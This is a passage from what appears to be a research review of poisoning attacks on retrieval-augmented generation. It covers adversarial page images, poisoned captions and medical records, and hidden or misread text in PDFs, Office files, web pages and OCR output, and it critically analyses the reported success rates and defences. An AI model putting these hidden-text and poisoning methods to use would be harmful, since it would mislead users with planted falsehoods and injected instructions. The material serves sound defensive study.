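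On GME and ColPali, the attack image ranked first far less often when it targeted five queries instead of one. Zhuang and colleagues' images ranked first on ColPali for ten known queries at once, but they had no perturbation budget and did not have to control an answer. *One Pic is All it Takes* set its budget from tests on CLIP, where 8/255 was enough for near-perfect results. A larger budget might have raised the figures for GME and ColPali.

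The answer scores for one-query attacks should be compared with a baseline, because a false answer shares much of its wording and subject with the correct one. The baseline is 0.46, the score for images optimised for a different retriever and a different VLM. Images made for GME scored 0.97–1.00 when the VLM received them directly, so they controlled the answer. Images made for ColPali scored between 0.55 and 0.80, depending on the VLM, and the lowest score is not far above the baseline. The researchers think the optimisation could not balance its two objectives in these cases.

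### Attackers who don't know the models

When both the retriever and the VLM differed from the ones the attacker had used, no optimised image reached the top five in either the targeted or the universal attack. When only the VLM differed, images optimised for one query still ranked first 76% of the time, averaged over the retrievers, but the generated answers were no closer to the attacker's than the baseline.

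Images optimised against several models at once failed completely against models outside that set. Within the set, images from the one-query attack ranked first every time on CLIP and 40% of the time on ColPali. On GME they never ranked first, but 20% reached the top five.

A much simpler method did better. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 to draw an image that a retriever would return for a given question and that would lead to a given false answer. The image didn't have to look like a document page.

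| Image generator | First on CLIP, % | First on GME, % | First on ColPali, % | Answer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 60 | 0.40–0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.63–0.88 |

All of Gemini's images reached the top five on all three retrievers. For retrieval alone, they did at least as well as images optimised with the models' weights, though again there were only five attempts. GPT-5's images were better at producing the false answer. The researchers attribute the partial success of both to text in the images, which the retriever and the VLM can read. If they are right, this is a visual version of PoisonedRAG's trick of putting the question into the document.

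They conclude that black-box attacks are ineffective against these systems. This seems right for attacks that must control both retrieval and the answer, but Gemini's results don't support it for retrieval alone. The test wasn't strictly black-box, because the published prompt names the retriever and the VLM. But an image generator can't compute gradients from a model's name, so leaving the names out would probably make little difference.

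The method also depends on the attacker knowing the question. Drawn images ranked first for about half of the targets with two unrelated queries, but for only 1% with five related queries. They never reached the top five in the universal attack.

### The modality gap

*One Pic is All it Takes* explains CLIP's weakness to universal attacks with the modality gap, the separation between text and image vectors in their shared embedding space. CLIP's training brings matching texts and images closer together than mismatched ones, but text and image vectors can still occupy different regions.

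A small example shows why this could matter. Suppose two queries have the vectors (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), and an adversarial image between them has the vector (1, 0, 0). In a model with a gap, the matching pages might have the vectors (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, −0.6, 0.8). Without a gap, they might have the vectors (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0). For either query, the scores are as follows.

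| Model | Matching page | Other page | Adversarial image |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a gap | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0.80 |
| Without a gap | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The gap lowers every genuine page's score without changing their order, so it doesn't harm ordinary search. But an image on the queries' side of the gap avoids this reduction and outranks every genuine page. In the model without a gap, the same image ranks second for both queries, which resembles the occasional top-5 results on GME and ColPali.

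The evidence for this explanation is a set of UMAP plots. UMAP reduces vectors to two dimensions and is designed to keep neighbours together. In CLIP's plot, the queries and pages form separate clusters, and the adversarial images lie among the queries. GME's and ColPali's plots show no such separation.

UMAP can distort distances, though, so the plots don't measure how wide the gap is or how much of the attack's success it explains. ColPali represents each page with many vectors, so its plot uses distances derived from MaxSim and is harder to compare with the others.

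A more serious problem is that the three retrievers differ in many other ways. CLIP is the smallest and by far the worst at finding the correct page, so an adversarial image can outrank that page more easily even without a gap. A more direct test would shift CLIP's image vectors to close the gap and then repeat the attack on the altered model.

Late interaction may also explain ColPali's resistance, but it can't explain GME's, because GME keeps a single vector per page and scores by cosine similarity. The universal image never ranked first with GME either, so something other than MaxSim must be able to stop these attacks, whether that is a smaller gap, better matching of genuine pages or both.

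### Captions as a way in

Many collections store each image with text, such as a caption or product description. If the retriever scores both the image and the text, an attacker can raise a record's rank by changing only the text.

*MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) attacks such collections by altering both the image and the text, in a targeted and an untargeted form. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, argue that strong changes to an image can lower its quality and give the attack away. Their own attack changes only the text. They consider retrievers that score a record by

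$$\text{score} = \alpha \, (e_q \cdot e_{\text{img}}) + (1 - \alpha)\,(e_q \cdot e_{\text{text}})$$

where $e_q$, $e_{\text{img}}$ and $e_{\text{text}}$ are the vectors of the query, the image and the accompanying text. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, an image similarity of 0.3 and a caption similarity of 0.6 give 0.45. A new caption with a similarity of 0.9 raises the score to 0.60.

The attack needs no gradients. GPT-4.1 mini writes several captions for an image and a target question, each containing the false information. The attacker discards captions whose similarity to the image is below a threshold, since an operator might check that captions match their pictures. The attacker then uses the remaining caption most similar to the question. Edemacu and Shokri call this a black-box attack, though the attacker needs at least a public model to compute the similarities.

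They tested it on the question sets from *MM-PoisonRAG*, which have 230 questions from MultimodalQA (MMQA) and 2,511 from WebQA. They added one poisoned caption per question. They then gave the answering model the top result for MMQA and the top two for WebQA. The table gives percentages with BLIP-2 as the answering model.

| Questions | Retriever | Correct record retrieved before the attack | Poisoned caption retrieved | Attack success on the answer |
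|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMQA | CLIP | 96.5 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| MMQA | FLAVA | 69.1 | 38.3 | 48.0 |
| MMQA | OpenCLIP | 97.8 | 43.5 | 53.0 |
| MMQA | SigLIP | 15.2 | 86.5 | 91.6 |
| WebQA | CLIP | 66.1 | 89.1 | 64.5 |
| WebQA | FLAVA | 68.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| WebQA | OpenCLIP | 78.5 | 94.1 | 66.7 |
| WebQA | SigLIP | 15.7 | 11.4 | 25.4 |

The study's headline figure of 91% comes from SigLIP on MMQA, where the retriever found the correct record for only 15% of questions before any attack. With the three retrievers that worked properly, attack success on MMQA was about 50%. Poor retrieval alone doesn't explain the 91%, because SigLIP retrieved just as poorly on WebQA but rarely returned the poisoned caption there.

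The last column also overstates the attack. In several rows, the answer success rate is higher than the share of questions for which the poisoned caption was retrieved. Edemacu and Shokri count a success whenever the model's answer appears in the poisoned caption, so some answers probably match by chance.

The damage to correct answers is clearer. With CLIP and BLIP-2 on WebQA, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 5.8%, even though the correct record was among the top two for 52.8% of the questions. The model evidently tended to answer from the false caption even when a genuine record was retrieved with it. Rewording the questions barely affected retrieval of the poisoned captions, which were about as similar to the images as genuine captions were.

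The modality gap may also help an attacker who can change captions. A caption is text, so in a model like CLIP its vector is already on the same side of the gap as the queries, whereas an attacker who can change only the image has to move the image's vector across. Edemacu and Shokri didn't compare their attack with one on images alone, so they don't show how much easier captions are to poison. Their poisoned captions also seem to accompany the image that answers the question. This gives the record a good image score from the start, so an unrelated image would need a more persuasive caption.

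### Medical images as the way in

Accompanying text doesn't always make retrieval easier to attack. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which the query is a medical image. The retriever compares it with stored images, and the text attached to the best match goes to the answering model. The attacker therefore alters the image to get it retrieved and the text to mislead the model.

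The attacker doesn't know the queries but has a sample of the collection. Chest X-rays look much alike, so the researchers expected a few typical images to be close to most queries. Their attack

1. groups the sample's image vectors into 40 clusters,
2. averages the 50 vectors closest to each cluster's centre to get a target,
3. picks an image that is already close to that target and moves it closer by projected gradient descent, with a budget of 16/255 per colour value, and
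4. has GPT-5 rewrite the attached text so that it is misleading but medically plausible.

The rewriting makes a finding sound more or less severe, replaces the diagnosis with one that looks similar and is about as common, or changes the urgency of the follow-up. The researchers avoided obvious errors because the answering model might correct them.

For attackers without the weights, they estimate the gradient by trying small random changes $u_i$ to the image:

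$$\nabla_x L \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{L(x + \sigma u_i) - L(x - \sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\, u_i$$

Each pair of trials measures whether the similarity $L$ rises or falls in one direction, and the average over $m$ directions approximates the gradient. The method requires many calls to the retriever's encoder but no access to its internals. Its retrieval success was comparable to the white-box version's.

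The tests covered five datasets of chest X-rays and tissue images and five answering models. Adding 40 poisoned records, always less than 1% of the collection, lowered the systems' performance by 8.78% on average. This average includes queries for which the retriever returned a genuine record. On true-or-false questions about the MIMIC-CXR X-rays, GPT-5 scored 73.2 with clean retrieval, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Under attack, it scored 63.5 with CLIP as the retriever. On the questions for which the retriever returned a poisoned record, it scored 50.0, lower than the 61.3 it scored without retrieval.

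Yang and colleagues also removed each half of the attack in turn. Performance recovered when they restored the genuine texts. It also recovered when they left the images unaltered, because the poisoned records no longer ranked highly often enough. Adding more poisoned records raised retrieval success towards 100%, but getting that high required a poisoning rate of 8% of the collection.

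## How text extraction, OCR, table parsing and chunking change what is indexed

When someone adds a PDF, an Office file or a web page to a text retriever's collection, software first extracts the text, which can differ from what a person sees on opening the file. The text attacks described so far mostly trade ranking against appearance, since a passage optimised to rank highly tends to look odd to a reader. If the extractor returns text that the page doesn't show, the attacker avoids this trade-off, because the hidden text can be anything, including the gibberish that HotFlip produces, without changing the visible page.

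Rendering each page and reading the image would avoid most of these differences, but it is expensive. Li (2026) estimates in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* that rendering an Office document and reading it with a vision-language model costs about a hundred times as much as extracting its text.

### The text layer of a PDF

A PDF page stores character codes, along with instructions for where to draw them. To display the page, a viewer looks up each code in a font, which contains the shape of the character. To extract the text, a program has to work out which character each code represents, and it uses different information:

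1. If the font has a table called ToUnicode, the program uses the character listed there.
2. If not, it works out the character from the name that the font gives to the shape.
3. If there are no usable names, it treats the code itself as the character's number.

The PDF standard doesn't require the shapes and the extracted characters to agree. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, searched systematically for places where they can differ. They had a language model go through a machine-readable version of the standard and propose ambiguities, then generated 532 groups of test files and ran them through open-source PDF programs. In 72 groups, the programs extracted different text from the same file. Many of these had the same cause, and the researchers reduced them to 25 "extraction gaps", 14 of which had no counterpart in earlier work on attacking language models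 through PDFs. The gaps belong to four families:

- **Semantic overrides** (3 gaps) attach the wrong characters to visible text. In one, a code still draws "R", but the ToUnicode table lists it as "A", so every R in that font becomes an A in the extracted text. Another uses ActualText, an accessibility feature that supplies replacement text for part of a page. The page shows "SAFE" and the extractor returns "FRAUD".
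- **Hidden semantic injection** (11 gaps) adds text that readers can't see. It may be transparent, white on white, almost infinitely small, beyond the edge of the page, underneath another object or in a layer that is switched off.
- **Reading-order splits** (3 gaps) store visible words in a different order from the one in which people read them. A reader goes across two columns and sees A B C D E F, but an extractor that follows the file returns A C E B D F.
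- **Font-decoding splits** (8 gaps) use fonts with missing or misleading information, so that extractors have to guess. One page shows "ABC" and yields "CAB". In another case, some extractors read the bytes in pairs and turn English text into Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.

Overrides and hidden text let an attacker add words to the index. Fonts that display one character but decode to another are better suited to removing words, because a page that people see as English but that is indexed as unrelated characters is unlikely to match an English query.

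The researchers made a one-page PDF containing a unique string for each gap and tested 16 programs. Ten, including Adobe Acrobat, can both display pages and extract text. The other six, including Unstructured (the baseline in *ColPali*), convert documents to text for other software. The table gives the share of program and gap combinations in which the program extracted the misleading text, calculated from the study's counts.

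| Family | Gaps | Ten programs that also display pages, % | Six text pipelines, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | 57 | 33 |
| Hidden semantic injection | 11 | 84 | 88 |
| Reading-order split | 3 | 47 | 33 |
| Font-decoding split | 8 | 44 | 48 |

Every program had gaps, ranging from 9 of the 25 in Acrobat to 22 in Pdfium. The six text pipelines matter most for retrieval, and hidden text, the simplest method, was the most reliable against them. Two of the pipelines, PyPDF and PDFMiner, extracted all 11 kinds of hidden text. All six followed the altered ToUnicode table, but none used ActualText, so the "SAFE" and "FRAUD" trick would not affect an index built with them. The low figures for font decoding are less reassuring than they look, because in many of the remaining cases the program returned an error or no text.

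These were artificial files, so Liu and Ming also inserted 14 of the gaps into an existing PDF without changing how its first page looked. They report that each inserted string was recovered by at least one of the six pipelines. For the two gaps that use ActualText, this is hard to reconcile with the main test, but the results for the others suggest that those methods work in ordinary documents.

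### Commercial services that accept PDFs

Liu and Ming then tested seven commercial services in March 2026 with more realistic documents. They asked each model to summarise a short article or answer a question, and counted a gap as exposed if the model repeated the false content in at least one of ten attempts. This lenient criterion made little difference, because of the 169 combinations of service, gap and task that produced the false content at least once, 161 did so in at least eight of ten attempts. When the researchers removed the gaps from the files, none of 1,260 control runs produced the false content.

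| Model | Gaps exposed through the API | Gaps exposed through web chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen (different models) | 17 | 13 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

Gemini's web chat resisted all 25 gaps when the file had one page. The researchers then added harmless pages before the page that carried the attack. The service still resisted every gap at 40 and 80 pages, but at 120 pages it was exposed to 21. Google doesn't document how it processes these files, but the service probably reads images of the pages in shorter files and switches to text extraction in longer ones to save money. An operator who tests a document system only with short files could therefore miss the problem, and an attacker could trigger it by making the file longer. At 120 pages the web chat was also exposed to more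 gaps than the API, so the two probably use different extractors.

The ingestion software seems to matter more than the model. Three Anthropic models of different sizes were exposed to the same 15 gaps, while GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 through OpenAI's API and 17 through Microsoft's Azure. The same applies to people who build their own retrieval systems. LangChain, a popular framework for building them, offers several PDF loaders. Liu and Ming tested seven and could tell them all apart by their output on just two test files. One file showed "LARK-27" with a hidden "XQ9" after it. Some loaders returned "LARK-27XQ9", one returned "XQ9LARK-27", one returned "LARK-27X", and one dropped the hidden part. They propose that auditors use such files to identify an unknown extractor, but an attacker who can see what a system extracts could do the same.

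In all of these tests, the model received the file directly. Liu and Ming discuss what would happen in a RAG system, where a retriever first has to find the document, but they do not measure it.

### What extraction throws away

Once an extractor returns hidden text, nothing in the text shows that it was hidden. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) studies this problem with a dataset of 29,322 one-page PDFs derived from 4,983 base documents. Of these PDFs, 9,774 contain hidden instructions to a language model, and the rest are clean originals or harmless variants of the same documents.

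The researchers varied where they placed the hidden text (off the page, near the margin or in the middle) and how they hid it (invisible mode, tiny type, white or low-contrast text). They accepted an altered file only if raw extraction found the text and an OCR-based check of the rendered page confirmed that it was hidden as intended. Because the base documents come from a generator with 14 templates, they are simpler and more uniform than real files.

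PromptGuard, a public classifier for injected instructions, missed many of the attacks when given only the extracted text. A detector that combined the text with information about the PDF's structure, such as the number of text objects outside the page, reached an F1 score of 0.960 on 2,919 files not used in training. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Models that used only structural features were poor at distinguishing attacks from their harmless variants.

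A simple word-frequency model achieved a perfect score using the text alone, but it failed the researchers' checks for shortcuts, probably because it had learned to recognise how they made the files. This is a risk with any synthetic dataset, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian say their results don't show that the detectors would work broadly on real documents. The hidden texts in this dataset are also commands, so a classifier trained on them isn't trained to recognise the ordinary false statements that a poisoned document can consist of.

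### Office files

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are ZIP archives of XML files that store content separately from the rules for displaying it. For example, a spreadsheet cell can store 1,000,000 with a number format that divides by a thousand, so Excel displays $1,000. Li tested ten common extractors on this and other differences between stored and displayed content by placing unique strings at many locations in Office files and checking which ones appeared in the extracted text.

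In 31 kinds of location, at least one extractor's output differed from the normal view in Office. In 19 of them, the extractor returned text that a reader would not see, and in the other 12 it dropped visible text. PowerPoint extractors mostly added text. One of them, markitdown, returned nine kinds of invisible content, including speaker notes, hidden slides and text beyond the edge of the slide. Word extractors mostly lost text. Both python-docx and Unstructured dropped six kinds of visible content, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes.

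Extractors can also change the meaning of text that they do return:

- Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned 1,000,000 where Excel displays $1,000.
- Four of the five PowerPoint extractors returned four text boxes in the wrong order. With boxes shifted by less than a pixel, a slide that reads "Contractor indemnifies Client" becomes "Client indemnifies Contractor".
- All six Word extractors joined neighbouring pieces of text without a space. An extractor that also reads hidden text turns a hidden "un" followed by a visible "authorized" into "unauthorized".

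Such changes would probably have little effect on ranking, because dense retrievers are not very sensitive to word order, a weakness that Wang and colleagues' DIGA attack also exploits. A retriever would tend to find the reversed contract for the same questions as the correct one, and the language model would receive the opposite answer. Changing the answer is enough for an attacker who starts with a relevant document, but making an irrelevant document rank would require adding hidden text.

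Li measured the second effect by giving Office files to four chat assistants and four coding agents, testing each of five attacks ten times on each system. The systems adopted the false reading without noting a discrepancy in 64% of the 400 trials. The number format attack succeeded most often, in 88% of its trials. Agents that unpacked the file and examined its parts often noticed the discrepancy. Results could differ widely between systems from the same company, as when Google's chat assistant failed in every trial and its coding agent failed in 22%.

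To check that extraction was responsible, Li then gave three models only the extracted text for four of the attacks. All three gave the false answer every time, but always answered correctly when the text came from a clean version of the file. Neither experiment involved searching a collection.

Blocking files with features such as speaker notes or hidden text would not work well, because these features are common. In a sample of 2,229 real files, 71% of presentations had speaker notes and 56% of Word documents had footers. Hidden text appeared in 7% of Word documents, and 7% of spreadsheets used number formats that materially changed a value. Even without an attacker, an index built from such files includes text that readers don't see and omits text that they do. Li's alternative, a program called Prism, applies Office's own display rules before passing on the text. This takes about half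 a millisecond for a Word or Excel file, but slides usually need rendering, which takes about 12 seconds.

### Web pages

Web pages also contain text that browsers don't display. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) tested five ways of using it to insert instructions into a RAG system, with a collection of 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts. Some pages carry the instruction in hidden elements or in elements placed off the screen. Others carry it in image descriptions (alt text) or in ARIA labels, which screen readers use. The last group uses zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen.

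They also tested two ways of cleaning pages during ingestion. Sanitisation neutralises hidden elements and risky attributes, and Unicode normalisation removes invisible characters and replaces many unusual ones with standard forms. The table shows the percentage of queries in which the language model followed the injected instruction.

| Where the instruction was | No cleaning | Sanitisation | Normalisation |
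|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden elements | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 |
| Off-screen elements | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 |
| Alt text | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 |
| ARIA labels | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 |

Each method works against some carriers but barely affects others, and neither reduced the success of ARIA labels much. The low success rate for ARIA labels is harder to interpret, because the extractor may have dropped them, the retriever may have ranked those pages lower, or the model may have ignored the instruction. The prompt in these tests also told the model not to follow instructions found in documents. A model that refuses such instructions may still accept false statements, so the success rate is weak evidence of how well false statements would work.

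### Attacks on OCR

OCR reads the rendered page, so it can't pick up text that is in the file but isn't rendered. To get text past OCR and into the index, an attacker has to alter the page image instead. However, many pipelines run OCR only when a file has no text layer, so an attacker can probably avoid OCR by including one.

If OCR does run, an attacker might try to make it misread the page. Such attacks date back to at least 2018, but the earlier ones used the recognition model's gradients. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to attack DeepSeek-OCR without gradients. DeepSeek-OCR is a generative model that writes out the text of a page much as a chatbot writes an answer. The attacker can submit an image and see only the resulting text.

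The attack needs a number that shows whether a change to the image is helping. It uses the similarity between two texts $a$ and $b$,

$$\rho(a,b) = \frac{2M}{|a| + |b|}$$

where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are their lengths and $M$ is the number of characters in matching blocks. "Invoice" and "invoke", for instance, share the blocks "invo" and "e", so $M$ = 5 and $\rho$ = 10/13, or about 0.77. To damage the output, the attacker tries to lower its similarity to the original reading. To insert chosen text, the attacker tries to raise its similarity to that text.

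Like Yang and colleagues' attack on medical images, this attack estimates the gradient from small random changes to the image. At each step, the attacker submits eight altered versions, uses the estimate to adjust the image, and submits it once more to check the result. No colour value may change by more than 8/255. With 20 steps and one initial reading, a page takes at most 181 submissions.

Sun, Li and colleagues defined success as a similarity of 0.05 or less, and none of the nine pages in their pilot reached it. Attempts to insert chosen text also failed. The strongest result came from a demonstration page outside the formal test, where the model began repeating itself. The output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters, and the similarity fell to 0.057. By the similarity formula, only about 1,000 characters still matched the original reading.

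The threshold may be stricter than an attacker needs. A page could drop out of the search results long before its text becomes unrecognisable, for example if the OCR model misreads the one name that people search for. But this would hide a page, and the pilot gives no evidence that an attacker can use the method to make a page rank for chosen queries. The pilot is also an incomplete test of one model, so a better search might do considerably more damage.

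The simplest attack on an OCR pipeline is to print the poisoned text on the page where OCR can read it. This requires no optimisation, but people can see the text too.

### Ordinary recognition errors

OCR also changes the index when nobody is attacking it. In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026) collected 570 business documents with features that cause trouble in practice, such as very wide charts, handwriting and tables that continue on the next page. They ran ten OCR systems on the documents and used the output in a RAG system. The system retrieved 100 chunks with the BGE-M3 retriever, rescored them with a second model, and gave the best ten to GPT-5.

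The table shows how many percentage points context recall and answer accuracy fell when the system used text from PaddleOCR-VL, the best of the ten OCR systems on these documents, instead of a manually corrected transcript. Context recall is the share of the necessary evidence that the retrieved chunks contain, and answer accuracy measures whether the final answer is correct.

| Document type | Loss of context recall | Loss of answer accuracy |
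|---|---|---|
| Very long or very wide pages | about 22 | 20–22 |
| Several columns | 19.6 | 32.0 |
| Tables across pages | 11.1 | 22.0 |
| Formatting that carries meaning | 10.6 | 41.2 |

On very long and very wide pages, almost all of the loss occurs at the retrieval stage. But when a document's formatting carries meaning, the retriever often finds the right passage and the answer is still wrong. In one example, a contract has "ninety (90)" crossed out and "sixty (60)" written beside it. The OCR output reads "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". Every character is correct, but without the strikethrough the language model can't determine which number applies.

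An attacker could exploit the same weakness without making imperceptible changes to pixels. A false statement that is crossed out looks cancelled to a reader but is indexed as an ordinary statement. The study did not test this attack, and its documents were not adversarial.

Context recall can fall because the right chunk drops from tenth place to eleventh or because OCR never produced the relevant words, so the losses in recall are also not a direct measure of ranking. The pattern of losses across document types stayed about the same when BM25 or a Qwen3 retriever replaced BGE-M3, so it is not specific to BGE-M3.

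Skipping OCR does not always improve retrieval. The comparison by Qiao and colleagues clearly favoured page images, but *Lost in OCR Translation?* (Most, Winjum and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion using 4,196 pages from a US government archive, which ranged from digital originals to barely legible scans. An OCR pipeline coped better with unfamiliar documents of varying quality, while page-image retrieval did well on documents like those used to fine-tune it. The OCR model, Llama 3.2, had 90 billion parameters and the page-image retriever had 7 billion, so the result reflects model size as well as approach.

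### Tables

A table's meaning depends on which row and column each value belongs to, and plain text has no rows or columns. Suppose a manual contains this table:

| Pump | Maximum pressure (psi) | Maximum temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 90 |

A parser that preserves a table's structure can output HTML, which keeps each cell in its row and column. A simpler extractor that reads across the rows may return "Pump Maximum pressure (psi) Maximum temperature (°C) A 80 120 B 60 90". A reader can still work out that pump B's maximum pressure is 60 psi. But if the extractor reads down the columns, it puts the numbers for both pumps together, and if it also skips an empty cell, there may be no way to tell which number belongs to which pump.

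The effect on retrieval is worst when a table continues on another page. The second page might contain only "B 60 90", because the column headings are on the first. A retriever is unlikely to match that chunk to a question about pump B's maximum pressure. The chunk with the headings may rank highly instead, although it contains the limit for a different pump.

Table parsing errors are common even in good systems. Hunyuan-OCR scored 91.8 out of 100 for table structure on OmniDocBench, a standard benchmark, but 52.5 on the business documents that Sun, wangdexian and colleagues collected. Its text score fell less, from 95.8 to 86.1. The best system on the business documents scored 72.0 for tables.

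The benchmark's questions with names like "Structural Alignment Attack" are difficult questions about genuine tables. Neither this study nor the studies of PDF and Office files tested table parsers on tables designed to mislead them. The closest evidence comes from Liu and Ming's reading-order gaps, in which extraction reads the visible words in a grid column by column, and from Li's tests with hidden spreadsheet rows and altered number formats. Both suggest that an attacker could attach a value to the wrong heading or supply rows that readers can't see. How often a full table parser would accept such a file is unknown.

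### From extracted text to search results

Extracted text still has to pass through chunking and ranking before it can affect an answer, and most of these studies stop earlier.

| Study | Were the files adversarial? | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Ming | yes | extracted text and answers |
| Thienpreecha and Subramanian | yes | whether detectors found hidden text |
| Li | yes | extracted text and answers |
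| Sun, Li and colleagues | yes | OCR output |
| Guo and Wei | yes | changes in ranking, and whether the model followed instructions |
| Sun, wangdexian and colleagues | no | evidence among the retrieved chunks, and answers |
| Most and colleagues | no | retrieval accuracy and answers |

Only Guo and Wei measured ranking with poisoned documents. They used mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result. Poisoning affected the ranking more when more pages were poisoned, with both BM25 and dense retrievers, and cleaning the pages reduced the effect. On a collection without poison, cleaning lowered MRR slightly, from 0.462 to 0.450.

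These results show that poisoned content can survive ingestion and affect a ranking, but they don't measure how often a poisoned page reaches the top results. MRR can change when a genuine page moves from second to third place, whether or not a poisoned page is responsible. The study also defines the change in MRR as the difference between a cleaned and an uncleaned system, which measures the benefit of cleaning more directly than the strength of the attack. Success@*k* for poisoned pages would have been easier to compare with other work on corpus poisoning.

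Chunking might be expected to break up poisoned passages, but the usual settings tend to preserve them. Most systems let neighbouring chunks overlap so that they don't cut sentences in half. If chunks hold $c$ tokens and overlap by $o$, a new chunk starts every $c - o$ tokens. A passage of length $\ell$ therefore begins at most $c - o - 1$ tokens after the start of some chunk, and it fits inside that chunk if

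$$(c - o - 1) + \ell \le c, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \ell \le o + 1$$

Guo and Wei's chunks overlapped by 128 tokens, so a 50-token passage like those Zhong and colleagues made would always appear whole in at least one chunk, whatever the chunk size.

The other text in the chunk can still dilute the passage. If a chunk's similarity to a query were the average over its tokens, with 0.9 for the 50 poisoned tokens and 0.2 for the rest, it would be 0.34 for a chunk of 256 tokens and 0.25 for one of 768. Real encoders don't average like this, but the example shows why a passage optimised on its own may rank lower after ingestion. An attacker who controls the whole file can avoid this dilution by filling all the hidden text with poison.

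In Guo and Wei's tests, changing the chunk size between 256, 512 and 768 tokens changed the success rate of injected instructions by at most about 2 percentage points. This result does not apply to passages optimised for a retriever's vectors, which are probably more sensitive to the text around them.

Very short hidden text can survive extraction when longer passages don't. In Liu and Ming's tests, Kimi's file extraction removed most hidden paragraphs that stood alone, but it often kept hidden text of only a few characters when it was on the same line as visible text. Such a small addition is unlikely to make an irrelevant page rank highly, but it can change the answer in a page that already ranks highly.

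Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the query together with each candidate chunk and rescores the chunk. This makes the first stage easier for an attacker, because a poisoned chunk only has to be among the candidates, and there may be 100 of them. Vec2Text passages, for example, reached the top 100 far more often than the top ten. A reranker would probably demote most HotFlip passages, since they almost never work on a model they were not optimised for. A fluent passage that repeats the question and gives a plausible false answer has a much better chance of ranking high, because a reranker scores how well a text appears to answer the query without checking whether the answer is true.

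## Whether page-image retrieval is more exposed than text retrieval

Zhuang and colleagues claim in their abstract that their success rates "notably exceed" those of equivalent attacks on text retrievers. They didn't attack any text retrievers themselves, so the claim depends on results from other papers, which support it for some text retrievers and contradict it for others. The retrievers also differ in much more than document format, and no published experiment isolates the effect of format.

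### One inserted document

The table shows the success rates of one adversarial document on unseen questions from Natural Questions (NQ). The text results come from Zhong and colleagues, who used 50-token passages, and from Li and colleagues, who reran Zhong's attack.

| Retriever | Documents | Collection | k | Success@k, % | Rerun, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSE | page images | 1.2 million | 10 | 41.9 | – |
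| ColPali | page images | 1.2 million | 10 | 26.4 | – |
| Contriever | text | 2.7 million | 20 | 84.2 | 80.1 |
| Contriever-ms | text | 2.7 million | 20 | 0.5 | 48.4 |
| ANCE | text | 2.7 million | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DPR-nq | text | 2.7 million | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DPR-mul | text | 2.7 million | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ColBERT | text | 2.7 million | 20 | 0.1 | – |

The difference in *k* doesn't matter for most of these comparisons, because a success rate can't fall as *k* increases. DSE ranked the adversarial image first for 11.8% of questions, while DPR, ANCE and ColBERT each placed the adversarial passage in the top 20 for a far smaller share. However, Contriever's success rate of 84.2% in the top 20 is higher than DSE's 70.0% in the top 100. On the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, one adversarial passage reached the top 20 for 75.2% of queries with Contriever, but for at most 2.4% with Contriever-ms,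 ANCE and the two DPR models.

Whether the claim holds for Contriever-ms depends on which success rate is used. It clearly holds against the original 0.5%, but the rerun found 48.4%. Zhuang and colleagues give no top-20 figure for DSE, but its success rate rises by roughly 30 percentage points for every tenfold increase in *k*, so it would be about 50% for the top 20. The same estimate for ColPali is about a third. If the rerun is right, Contriever-ms is about as exposed to a single document as DSE and more exposed than ColPali.

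Page-image retrieval looks more exposed when the comparison is with newer text retrievers. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* tested six text retrievers with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Even with 50 adversarial documents, the attack put one in the top 20 for at most 20.7% of NQ questions on any of them. Late-interaction models show a similar difference. Zhong and colleagues needed 50 passages of 250 tokens to reach the top 20 for 20.1% of questions on ColBERT, while a single image reached the top 10 for 26.4% on ColPali.

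However, results for the text retrievers alone range from 0% to 84% in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, with the same questions, passages and attack. Both page-image results fall within that range, so a difference between a text retriever and a page-image retriever could easily come from the models rather than their formats.

### What differs besides format

| | DSE experiment | Text experiment |
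|---|---|---|
| Base model | vision-language model, 2 billion parameters | BERT-style encoders, 110 million parameters for Contriever |
| Retriever's training | matching queries to page images | varies, from no labelled pairs (Contriever) to NQ questions (DPR-nq) |
| Genuine documents | whole-page screenshots | short passages |
| Top results counted | 1, 5, 10 and 100 | 20 |
| Change per step | every colour value | at most one token |
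| Number of steps | 3,000 | 5,000 |

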